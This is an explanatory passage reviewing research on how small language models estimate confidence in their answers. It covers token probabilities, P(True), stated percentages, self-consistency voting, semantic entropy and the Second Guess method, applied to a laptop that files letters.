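Gabriel and Wang tested the first-token measure on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.820. A method that needs much more computation, generating ten further answers and measuring how many agree in meaning with the original, reached 0.793. The difference was statistically clear in only three of the six combinations of model and test, so it is fair to call the two methods about equally good. The first-token measure was also less affected by answer length. Among answers of the same correctness,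 its link with length almost vanished on PopQA, though a weak one remained on TriviaQA for two of the models.

The method works because the first token of a short answer often determines the name or place. In a summary such as "Payment due 14 March", the first token reflects a choice of wording, and the date comes third. To use the method on summaries, the laptop would need to find the position where the fact appears, or ask the model for the date alone. Gabriel and Wang also caution that a model can give a false answer even when it assigns the first token a very high probability.

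### Answers that follow written reasoning

Many small models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning usually determines the final answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured how closely confidence matched accuracy on maths problems for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B got 93.8% of one set right, and the probabilities of its answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062. A model that was 100% confident in every answer would have the same ECE. Llama-3.1-8B got only 35% of a harder set right, and its ECE of 0.62 implies an average confidence of about 97%.

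Averaging token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and test. Right and wrong solutions differed slightly at many points, and the average combined these small differences. The resulting confidence scores were still untrustworthy. Llama's ECE on the harder set was 0.46, which puts its average confidence near 80% on a set where it got two out of three answers wrong.

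Zhou and colleagues distinguish the ability to separate easy questions from hard ones from the ability to separate right and wrong answers to the same question. A single AUROC can confuse the two. For example, suppose an easy question and a hard question have ten answers each, and nine of the easy question's answers are right but only one of the hard question's is. If every answer to the easy question scores 1 and every answer to the hard one scores 0, the AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, even though the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either question.

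On competition maths and difficult science questions, token certainty in their five models tended to be better at identifying the questions a model could answer than at picking the right answer to a given question, though in Gemma 4 E4B it did fairly well at both. For the laptop, token probabilities are therefore more useful for deciding which letters to leave for the owner than for choosing between two summaries of the same letter. Information about a question's difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about whether the answer was right was concentrated near the end.

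### What instruction tuning does

A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This tuning makes the model more useful but usually worsens its calibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After tuning, the ECE of the answer letters rose from 0.04 to 0.24 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B. When the tuned models were run without the conversational format, the ECE was still 0.24 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma, so most of the increase comes from the tuning rather than the format. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that on the harder MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.64,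 while its accuracy rose by only two points.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining tends to correct overconfidence, while tuning that rewards preferred answers does not. Pretraining penalises a model for putting too much probability on text that doesn't follow. If a base model had 70% confidence in answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce its training loss. They tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with 1 billion parameters or fewer. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and one tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

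A poorly calibrated model can still rank its answers well. Nguyen's tests and Gabriel and Wang's also used instruction-tuned models, and the models' probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones.

### What compression does

Storing parameters in fewer bits can also damage the ranking, although mild compression seems safe. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested 16-bit and roughly 5-bit versions of Llama-3-8B on the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions. Across four subjects, the AUROC of the average log-probability ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 for the 16-bit version and from 0.62 to 0.71 for the 5-bit version. It was highest for arts and lowest for science in both versions.

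At 4 bits the results vary more. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) compressed two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and tested them on four multiple-choice tests. The 8-bit and 6-bit versions behaved much like the originals. At 4 bits, the AUROC of the chosen letter's probability fell from 0.69 to 0.56 in the smaller model and from 0.78 to 0.75 in the larger one. At 3 bits, both models' answers and confidence signals were no better than chance.

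Khan and colleagues simulated the simplest rounding method, and better methods lose less. But in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), a more refined 4-bit method still lowered the AUROC of Mistral-7B's token probabilities from 0.98 to 0.94 on a medical sorting task and raised their ECE from 0.15 to 0.26. The ranking remained very good, so a 4-bit model can still have a useful signal if the task is easy enough.

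The laptop can't detect this damage from the model's average confidence. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that compression usually changed average confidence only slightly, though it fell by 6 to 13% for a few 4-bit models on particular tasks. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen, average confidence stayed at 68% after compression to 4 bits, while accuracy fell from 49% to 35%.

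## Can a small model judge its own answer when asked?

The program on the laptop can also get a confidence signal by asking the model about its answer, for example whether Bills is the right folder for a letter it has just filed there. Models of 3 to 9 billion parameters usually answer such questions better than chance, though often not by much. The probability the model gives to "yes" is more informative than a percentage it writes down, because small models write 95 or 100 after almost every answer.

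### Two ways to ask

To get a stated confidence, the program prompts the model to write a number after its answer, such as a percentage from 0 to 100. This works with any chat interface, even one that hides token probabilities. But the model generates the number like any other text, and the program receives only that number, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

The other way is to ask a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities behind the reply. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced this method as P(True). Their prompt repeats the question, shows the proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The signal is

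$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

Suppose the model has filed the payment reminder under Advertising. When asked whether that label is correct, it gives A (True) a probability of 0.45, B (False) 0.30 and other tokens the remaining 0.25, so P(True) is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. If the model wrote out its answer instead, it would most likely write "True", just as it would for a letter with a P(True) of 0.99.

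P(True) also depends less on wording than ordinary token probabilities do, because "Payment due 14 March" and "Amount due 14 March" can both get a high P(True). Computing it requires the model to process the letter a second time, which takes Gemma 4 E4B under two seconds for 2,000 tokens.

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. They measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than answers overall, and the difference was greater for larger models. Without examples in the prompt, many P(True) values were close to 0.5 regardless of the answer. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the models rank right answers above wrong ones.

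Models also judged each other's answers. Larger models were better judges, but smaller models' answers were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging. A small model judging its own answers is therefore a weaker judge with an easier task, so its AUROC could be higher or lower than a large model's.

### Five models, nine scores

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared five models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 E4B and Mistral's Ministral-3-3B. The models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA (which invite common misconceptions), 1,531 from MMLU and 1,000 from MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions). They wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and GPT-OSS-120B marked them against reference answers.

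For P(True), each model wrote one answer by greedy decoding and then judged it. The other eight scores start from four answers drawn at a temperature of 1:

- The sum and the average of the log-probabilities involve no self-judgement. The answer with the highest value wins, and that value is its confidence.
- In Sample and Select, the model sees the answers labelled A to D and picks one. The log-probability of the chosen letter is the confidence.
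- In Sample and Eval, the model gets a yes-or-no question about each answer, and the highest probability of "yes" wins. A variant also shows the model the other candidates.
- Hybrid picks an answer by letter, then takes the confidence from a yes-or-no question about it.
- Sample and Select and Hybrid each have a version with an extra option, "None of the above".

The table averages the published AUROCs over the three datasets. The last row gives the average accuracy of the single answer that P(True) judges.

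| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Average log-probability | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Sample and Select | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Sample and Select, with "none" | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
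| Sample and Eval | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Sample and Eval, others shown | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hybrid | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Hybrid, with "none" | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 53% | 47% | 35% | 31% |

Accuracy falls from left to right, as the models get smaller, but AUROC doesn't. The contrast is sharpest on MedMCQA, where Ministral was right about 20% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 45%, yet Ministral's best score had the higher AUROC, 0.736 compared with 0.670.

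Elaborate methods add little for the three small models. P(True) averages 0.67 across them, and Hybrid with "None of the above" averages 0.68 but needs four answers and two more prompts. Average log-probability, which needs no follow-up question, scores 0.63.

### "None of the above"

Adding this option raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons for GPT-4.1 and Ministral, and in 26 of 30 across all five models. The gain averaged 0.07 for Sample and Select and 0.02 for Hybrid.

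A likely reason is that picking the best of four answers is a relative judgement. If all four are wrong, one may still look much better than the rest, and its letter gets a high probability. If three of them state the same fact in different words, the model may split its probability between three letters and look unsure of something it knows. The extra option gives the model somewhere to put its probability when every candidate looks bad. Hybrid subtracts that probability from the probability of "yes":

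$$s = P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{None of the above})$$

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one of the choices in MMLU questions with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration, because even their largest model chose it too rarely. Kapikiran and colleagues never let a model choose this option and used only the probability the model gave it. Even if that probability is too low, it can still rank the questions correctly as long as it is equally low on every question. The laptop could do the same by adding "none of these folders" to its list and never filing anything there.

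In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues improved a model's self-judgement on short answers by showing it several of its other attempts. In the newer results, doing this raised AUROC in only 7 of 15 cases.

### Does size matter?

Kapikiran and colleagues compare model sizes using the best of nine scores for each model and dataset, chosen on the same questions they report. An owner with no marked answers can't choose a score this way, and five different scores come first in at least one case. In 6 of the 15 cases, including GPT-4.1's 0.670 on MedMCQA, the best score is a log-probability, which involves no self-judgement.

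The main finding holds when both models use the same method. Ministral has a higher average than GPT-4.1 on eight of the nine scores, so the result doesn't come from picking each model's best method. But the size of its lead depends on the method. On MedMCQA, Ministral leads by 0.736 to 0.659 with Hybrid with "None of the above", but only by 0.652 to 0.639 with P(True). On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 leads on all five scores that use a yes-or-no question, with 0.71 to Ministral's 0.57 on P(True). A small model that has learned a misconception may give it as an answer and then rate that answer as correct.

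These differences are also uncertain. By a standard approximation, Ministral's 0.736 has a margin of error of about ±0.04. The five models come from different families, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. For example, GPT-OSS-120B had a P(True) AUROC close to 0.5 on every dataset, yet its summed log-probabilities gave the highest AUROC of any model on MedMCQA, 0.743. Its poor self-judgement may come from how it handles this kind of prompt rather than from its size.

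A good AUROC also doesn't make up for low accuracy. Suppose the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and each model keeps only the 20% of its MedMCQA answers with the highest scores. With the AUROCs above, Ministral would be right on about 41% of the answers it keeps, and GPT-4.1 on about 66%. Even without filtering, GPT-4.1 is right on 45% of its answers, which is more than Ministral would reach with filtering.

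Studies that vary model size within a family find that, among the smallest models, size affects how well a model judges its own answers. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, measured P(True) in five models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.77 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.89 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the AUROC of the average log-probability stayed at 0.56. When the larger Qwen answered only the half of the questions with the highest P(True), its error rate fell from 40% to 12%.

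An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did much worse than the similar-sized Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.46 on the same questions. On TruthfulQA, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama scored 0.36, which is below chance. In almost two out of three pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher P(True). Even the larger Qwen's P(True) fell to an AUROC of 0.67 there, compared with 0.74 for its summed log-probabilities. When Phalod rephrased the P(True) question as an audit of the answer, the smaller Qwen's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.55 to 0.62.

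*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found a similar rise and then a plateau. Models separated right from wrong answers at near chance with 1.5 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.78 at 7 billion, and mostly stayed between 0.73 and 0.83 from 14 to 72 billion. Phalod's result for Qwen2.5-1.5B shows that the lower limit on size isn't fixed, but a model that small needs testing before anyone relies on its judgement. Above about 7 billion parameters, model family and prompt seem to matter more than further increases in size.

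The reliability of stated confidence depends more clearly on model size. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) found that it generally improved with scale in reasoning models of 4 to 120 billion parameters, and was noticeably lower in the small ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) found it near chance below 2 billion parameters. Yet the confidence ratings themselves hardly reflect a model's ability. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own effort, ability and understanding varied more with size than their confidence ratings did.

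### Why written numbers do worse

When asked how confident they are in an answer, small models use very little of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions on a consumer graphics card and had them state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 92% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50.

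A pile-up at the top limits AUROC, because ties count as half. Suppose a model writes 100 after every right answer and after most wrong ones, and a lower number after a share $u$ of the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{u}{2}$$

A model that flags one in ten of its errors, with no false alarms, scores only 0.55. Cacioli's seven models scored between 0.53 and 0.68. Recalibration can't separate answers that were given the same confidence. The models' average confidence was lower on questions that more of them got wrong, so they were somewhat sensitive to difficulty, but it rarely changed the number they wrote.

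High stated confidence does the most harm on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee audited 15 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured stated confidence in five of them, which had 3 to 8 billion. On MMLU-Pro, these five were right 16 to 29% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher. Gemma 3 4B, for example, was right 16% of the time and stated a confidence of about 94%. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.61 to 0.78, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for the probabilities of the answer letters.

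On easier tests, where accuracy was closer to the high confidence the models stated, the gap between the two kinds of confidence mostly shrank or reversed. Karmakar and Chatterjee reported calibration error but not AUROC, so their audit doesn't show how well stated confidence ranked the answers. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) compared the rankings in models that read images. In three set-ups, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.56, 0.61 and 0.69, while answer-token probabilities had 0.95, 0.80 and 0.98.

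Sometimes the program can't find a number in the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee worded each question in several ways, always followed by the same request for a decimal between 0 and 1. When sorting film reviews into positive and negative, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in 94 to 99% of cases with three of the wordings, but in only 0.2% with a fourth. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the 0.2% to 32%. P(True) doesn't have this problem, because the program reads the probabilities of the two options directly, whatever the model would have written.

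Asking a model to state its confidence in words instead of a number can make its answers less accurate. When Cacioli tried a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the longer instruction disrupted the answers, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, most of which had previously got well over half the questions right. It is safer to save the answer first and ask about confidence in a follow-up prompt.

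### Getting more out of the number

If the software exposes token probabilities, the program can recover some of the information lost when the model writes a single number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the model's probability for every percentage from 0 to 100. A program could then average these percentages, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that after one letter the model gives "100" a probability of 0.95 and "60" a probability of 0.05, and after another it gives them 0.70 and 0.30. It would most likely write 100 both times, but the averages are 98 and 88.

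The program can also ask for several possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1, so that the model has to take alternatives into account before giving a number. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which this improved calibration on several sets of questions with a limited range of answers, especially for smaller models. The method isn't reliable, though, because Qwen3-4B became less well calibrated on olympiad maths problems. It suits filing better than maths because the model would only have to divide the probability between the folders, instead of listing every possible solution.

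### Scoring students' work

Stated confidence can work well on some tasks. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested it on 2,100 scoring decisions at Khan Academy, a non-profit education organisation. In each case, the models had to decide whether a student's conversation with a chatbot showed that the student understood a particular point in a maths problem. Three experts had judged every case. The models wrote a justification of up to 25 words, then a verdict, then the probability that the verdict was correct.

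| | Accuracy | AUROC | Different confidence values used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 0.857 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88% | 0.757 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90% | 0.678 | 3 |

Haiku gave a confidence below 77% in 139 decisions, about 7% of the total. Burleigh measured Haiku's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.21 on the low-confidence decisions and 0.83 on the rest. Haiku's stated confidence also tended to be lower on cases that the experts had spent longer on.

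Gemini's confidence was almost constant, averaging 99% where all three experts agreed and 98% where they didn't. Gemini used only three confidence values, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

The models Burleigh calls small are commercial models that run on their makers' servers, so an AUROC of 0.857 doesn't show how well a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop would do. Burleigh's task resembles the laptop model's work more than trivia questions do, since the model judges a text it is given and chooses between fixed labels. But Burleigh used only scoring criteria on which experts mostly agree. In the 10% of cases where one expert dissented, Haiku's AUROC fell to 0.62, partly because the "right" answer was in doubt.

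The laptop can check for Gemini's problem without any marked answers by counting how often each confidence value appears over a day or two. If nearly every document gets the same value, the values are useless. A wide spread doesn't prove they are useful, since GPT-5.4 nano used almost three times as many different values as Haiku but ranked its answers less well.

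## What does asking the same question again reveal?

A model that reports 99% confidence in every filing may still put the same letter in a different folder on the next run. The laptop can detect this by running the model again on the same letter and comparing the answers. Disagreement is a useful warning because a model that is guessing often changes its answer. But agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because some models repeat the same wrong answer every time.

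### Counting votes

Self-consistency, a 2022 method originally meant to improve accuracy, samples several chains of reasoning for one question and takes the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 40 samples raised the score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting can help even a model that is usually wrong. If 30% of its answers are right and the wrong ones are spread over many values, the right answer still gets the most votes.

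The size of the winning group also gives a confidence signal. For $K$ answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$, of which $\hat{a}$ is the most common,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat{a}]$$

If seven runs out of ten choose Bills, agreement is 0.7. For a one-word answer, this adds almost no information, because the runs only estimate a probability the laptop has already computed. A model that gives Bills a probability of 67% will choose it in about two runs out of three. Repetition is more useful when the same answer can be worded in many ways, or when the model reasons in writing before it answers.

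In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each, reasoning in writing before choosing a letter. Even when a run's answer differed from the most common one, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. The letter's probability therefore did not indicate that other runs had reached different answers.

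Bahuguna also found that voting often did harm. It raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 66%. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, extra votes make that answer more likely to win. Where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. These questions are far harder than filing, so the figures show a risk with hard material but don't estimate how voting would perform on the laptop's post.

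### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting votes is easy when the answers are folder names, but "Payment due 14 March" and "Amount due 14 March" should count as one answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, then used it to detect hallucinations. The method has three steps:

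1. Draw several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

In the simplest version, $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, and the semantic entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

In one example from *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026), Qwen2.5-0.5B answered the same four-option question five times and gave D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and contributes 0.53 bits of entropy, while the other three each have a share of 0.2 and contribute 0.46, for a total of 1.92. Five identical answers would give 0, and 1.92 is the highest value that five samples can reach with four options.

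Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug might name the right protein variant on one run and a similar but wrong one on the next. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning. It did about equally well at every model size.

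The grouping step can introduce its own errors. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer. They used GPT-3.5 to compare meanings, which an offline laptop can't use. The laptop could run a smaller model trained for such comparisons, or avoid the problem by asking for the amount and the date separately and comparing them as numbers.

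### When every answer is the same

Later work has found that many tuned models vary their answers too little for the method to work. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero on all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Token entropy did slightly better on the same questions, at 0.60. Raising the temperature to 1.5 only reduced the share of questions with a single group to 38%.

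Tuning appears to cause most of this. In a comparison on fewer questions, the answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B all fell into a single group on 1% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the tuned version. The rate was only 5.5% for a tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters and 1% for a tuned Mistral with 7 billion, so the problem depends heavily on the model. The figures also depend on how the answers are grouped. The 40% rose to 79% when Liu compared numerical representations of the answers instead of overlapping words.

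The entropy estimate also depends on the number of samples. A few samples miss rare answers, so they tend to underestimate entropy, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows for the usual sample sizes. On a programming task in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), average entropy rose from 1.44 bits with five samples to 2.84 with thirty and 3.17 with fifty. An entropy threshold chosen with ten samples therefore doesn't carry over to five.

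### Models with a billion parameters or fewer

Mudgal tested whether semantic entropy works in models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model answered every question five times. If the entropy of the five answers was above a threshold, the program passed the question to a larger model. Mudgal tried seven pairs of models on five tests, for a total of 35 settings.

Mudgal reports that average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of the 35 settings, for right and wrong answers alike. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly, seemed to help tell them apart. The largest gain was with SmolLM2-360M. Accuracy on two sets of school science questions rose from 15% to 65% when it could pass questions to the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini.

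The token figures are hard to reconcile with the varied answers. Mudgal reports a token entropy of 0.000 bits for the question that produced D, A, B, D and C, and attributes such values to token probabilities above 0.999. If D had that probability, the chance of three or more other letters in five samples would be about one in 100 million. Written reasoning before the letter explains the difference in Bahuguna's test, but it can't here. Mudgal capped responses at 128 tokens, which at less than 0.0005 bits each total less than 0.07 bits, and the answer can't vary more than the text that contains it. The entropy figures may therefore come from a different prompt or setting than the five samples, and they don't show that token probabilities are useless at this model size. Khan and colleagues found that the probability of the chosen letter had an AUROC of 0.69 in the uncompressed Qwen3-0.6B.

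Some of the accuracies are also implausibly low. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0% on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing would give 50%. Even on 20 questions, a guesser would get them all wrong only once in a million tries. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 5 to 8% on the same test. The most likely cause is that the program often failed to extract the answer from the model's reply, so part of the gain from the larger model may come from replies that were easier to parse. Stray formatting could also create extra groups, in which case semantic entropy would partly measure differences in formatting.

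Each setting had only 20 to 50 questions. SmolLM2-360M scored 70% on WinoGrande when paired with one larger model and 40% when paired with another, although both scores are for the small model alone. Mudgal set each threshold from 15 other questions, using only those the small model got right, which leaves about two questions when its accuracy is 15%.

Even if the scores were reliable, they wouldn't show how much semantic entropy contributed, because Mudgal didn't test sending the larger model all the questions or a random selection of them. The choice of larger model mattered a lot. SmolLM2-360M gained 26 points on average with Phi-3.5-mini, but only 3 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model from its own family. Phi-3.5-mini would fit on the laptop, so the owner could use it for everything.

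Gemma3-1B gave the clearest negative result. Its accuracy was between 40% and 65%, but it repeated its answers so consistently that semantic entropy stayed near zero on all five tests. Passing questions to a larger Gemma did not improve accuracy on any of them.

### Asking again with one more option

The laptop can also change the question slightly instead of relying on random draws. *Second Guess* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks a multiple-choice question once, then asks it again with "I don't know" inserted at a random position among the options. The program keeps the answer if the model picks the same option both times and otherwise withholds it.

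Aravindan and Kejriwal ran four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on four tests, with 100 questions for each pairing of model and test. Without the method, 40.25% of answers were wrong. With it, wrong answers fell to 20.12% of all questions, so the method withheld half of the wrong answers. They also report a composite risk of 29.44%, which counts both the wrong answers that the method let through and the right answers that it withheld. The 9.32-point difference is the share of questions where the method withheld a right answer, about one in six of the 59.75% originally answered correctly.

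Altogether it withheld 29% of the answers, and the error rate among the rest fell from 40% to about 29%. A signal with only two values has an AUROC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - r)$$

where $w$ and $r$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that it flags. With 0.50 and 0.156, this gives 0.67. That is about the same as P(True) for the small models that Kapikiran and colleagues tested on other questions.

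The models rarely chose the new "I don't know" option. Of the 322 wrong answers that the method withheld, 21 changed to "I don't know" and the other 301 changed to a different ordinary answer. Withholding only the "I don't know" replies would have caught 3% of the errors.

The extra option probably works by disturbing close decisions. A small change to the prompt can reverse the order of two folders with nearly equal scores, as rounding can in a compressed model. Inserting an option also moves some of the others to new letters. Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't test just reordering the options or using a different fifth option, so the words "I don't know" may not matter.

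They also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each test and compared the method with an entropy threshold, which withheld answers whose token entropy was unusually high. The table shows the combined results for both models, calculated from the published figures.

| | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Second Guess, before fine-tuning | 46% | 12% |
| Second Guess, after fine-tuning | 45% | 10% |
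| Entropy threshold, before fine-tuning | 23% | 10% |
| Entropy threshold, after fine-tuning | 23% | 10% |

Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that fine-tuning makes a model more confident in all its answers, so its entropy is less informative. Second Guess should be less affected, because it depends only on which option the model ranks first, and training can push that option's probability towards 1 without changing the ranking. On SuperGPQA, the hardest test, the entropy threshold stopped working and withheld none of either fine-tuned model's answers.

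Across all four tests, however, the threshold caught the same share of errors after fine-tuning as before. It looks worse on composite risk mainly because the fine-tuned models made fewer errors. Before fine-tuning, it withheld 68 wrong answers and 48 right ones. Afterwards it withheld 59 wrong answers and 54 right ones, so using it brought almost no benefit. Second Guess withheld 116 wrong answers and 52 right ones after fine-tuning. It held up better mostly because it was better at separating right from wrong answers from the start.

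The published comparison with self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own answer, is less reliable. On one test, self-evaluation cut Granite 3.3 2B's right answers from 47 to 34. The composite risk does not count those 13 losses, so the published averages make self-evaluation look better than it should.

Second Guess helps most when a model is often wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the easiest test, it withheld 32 of 86 wrong answers and 24 of 314 right ones, so almost half of the answers it withheld were correct. The laptop could apply it to filing by adding "I don't know" to the list of folders on a second pass. But Aravindan and Kejriwal tested only multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so their results don't cover summaries.

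### Two, five or ten answers

Asking again takes time and energy, though less than it first seems. The table below estimates both for forty documents a day. The laptop times assume 2,000-token letters, 100-token summaries and the speeds Google reports for Gemma 4 E4B. The battery figures are based on measurements from a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra in *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026). One summary used about 50 joules with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and over 300 joules with a 9-billion-parameter model. The percentages assume a 19-watt-hour battery and a separate run for every answer.

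| Answers per document | Laptop, reading the letter each time | Laptop, reading the letter once | Phone battery, 0.5B model | Phone battery, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 min | 4 min | 3% | 18% |
| 2 | 8 min | 6 min | 6% | 35% |
| 5 | 19 min | 14 min | 15% | 88% |
| 10 | 38 min | 28 min | 29% | 175% |

A laptop on mains power can easily generate ten answers, but a phone running the larger model would need almost two full charges a day to do the same. Short answers take much less computation to repeat. If the model writes only a folder name of about five tokens and the software keeps the processed letter in memory, filing the letter ten times takes about twice as long as filing it once. Second Guess can also reuse the processed letter if the list of folders comes after it in the prompt.

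Generating the answers side by side saves more. The processor fetches the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and one fetch can serve several answers. In *EdgeReasoning* (2025), which tested a 14-billion-parameter model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and similar devices, four parallel answers used less than 1.5 times the energy of one, and sixteen used about twice as much. Phones with a suitable AI processor can benefit too. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing eight answers at once used less energy for generation than a 3-billion-parameter model writing one.

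Repeated sampling is slowest with models that reason at length. At 25 tokens a second, a chain of 2,000 tokens takes 80 seconds, and ten in a row take over 13 minutes. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each extra sample improves the signal. The table gives AUROCs for the smallest of the three models tested, DeepSeek-R1-8B. The combined signal is the plain average of agreement and the confidence the model states in its answers.

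| | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, agreement | – | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Maths, stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Maths, combined | – | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Health, agreement | – | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Health, stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
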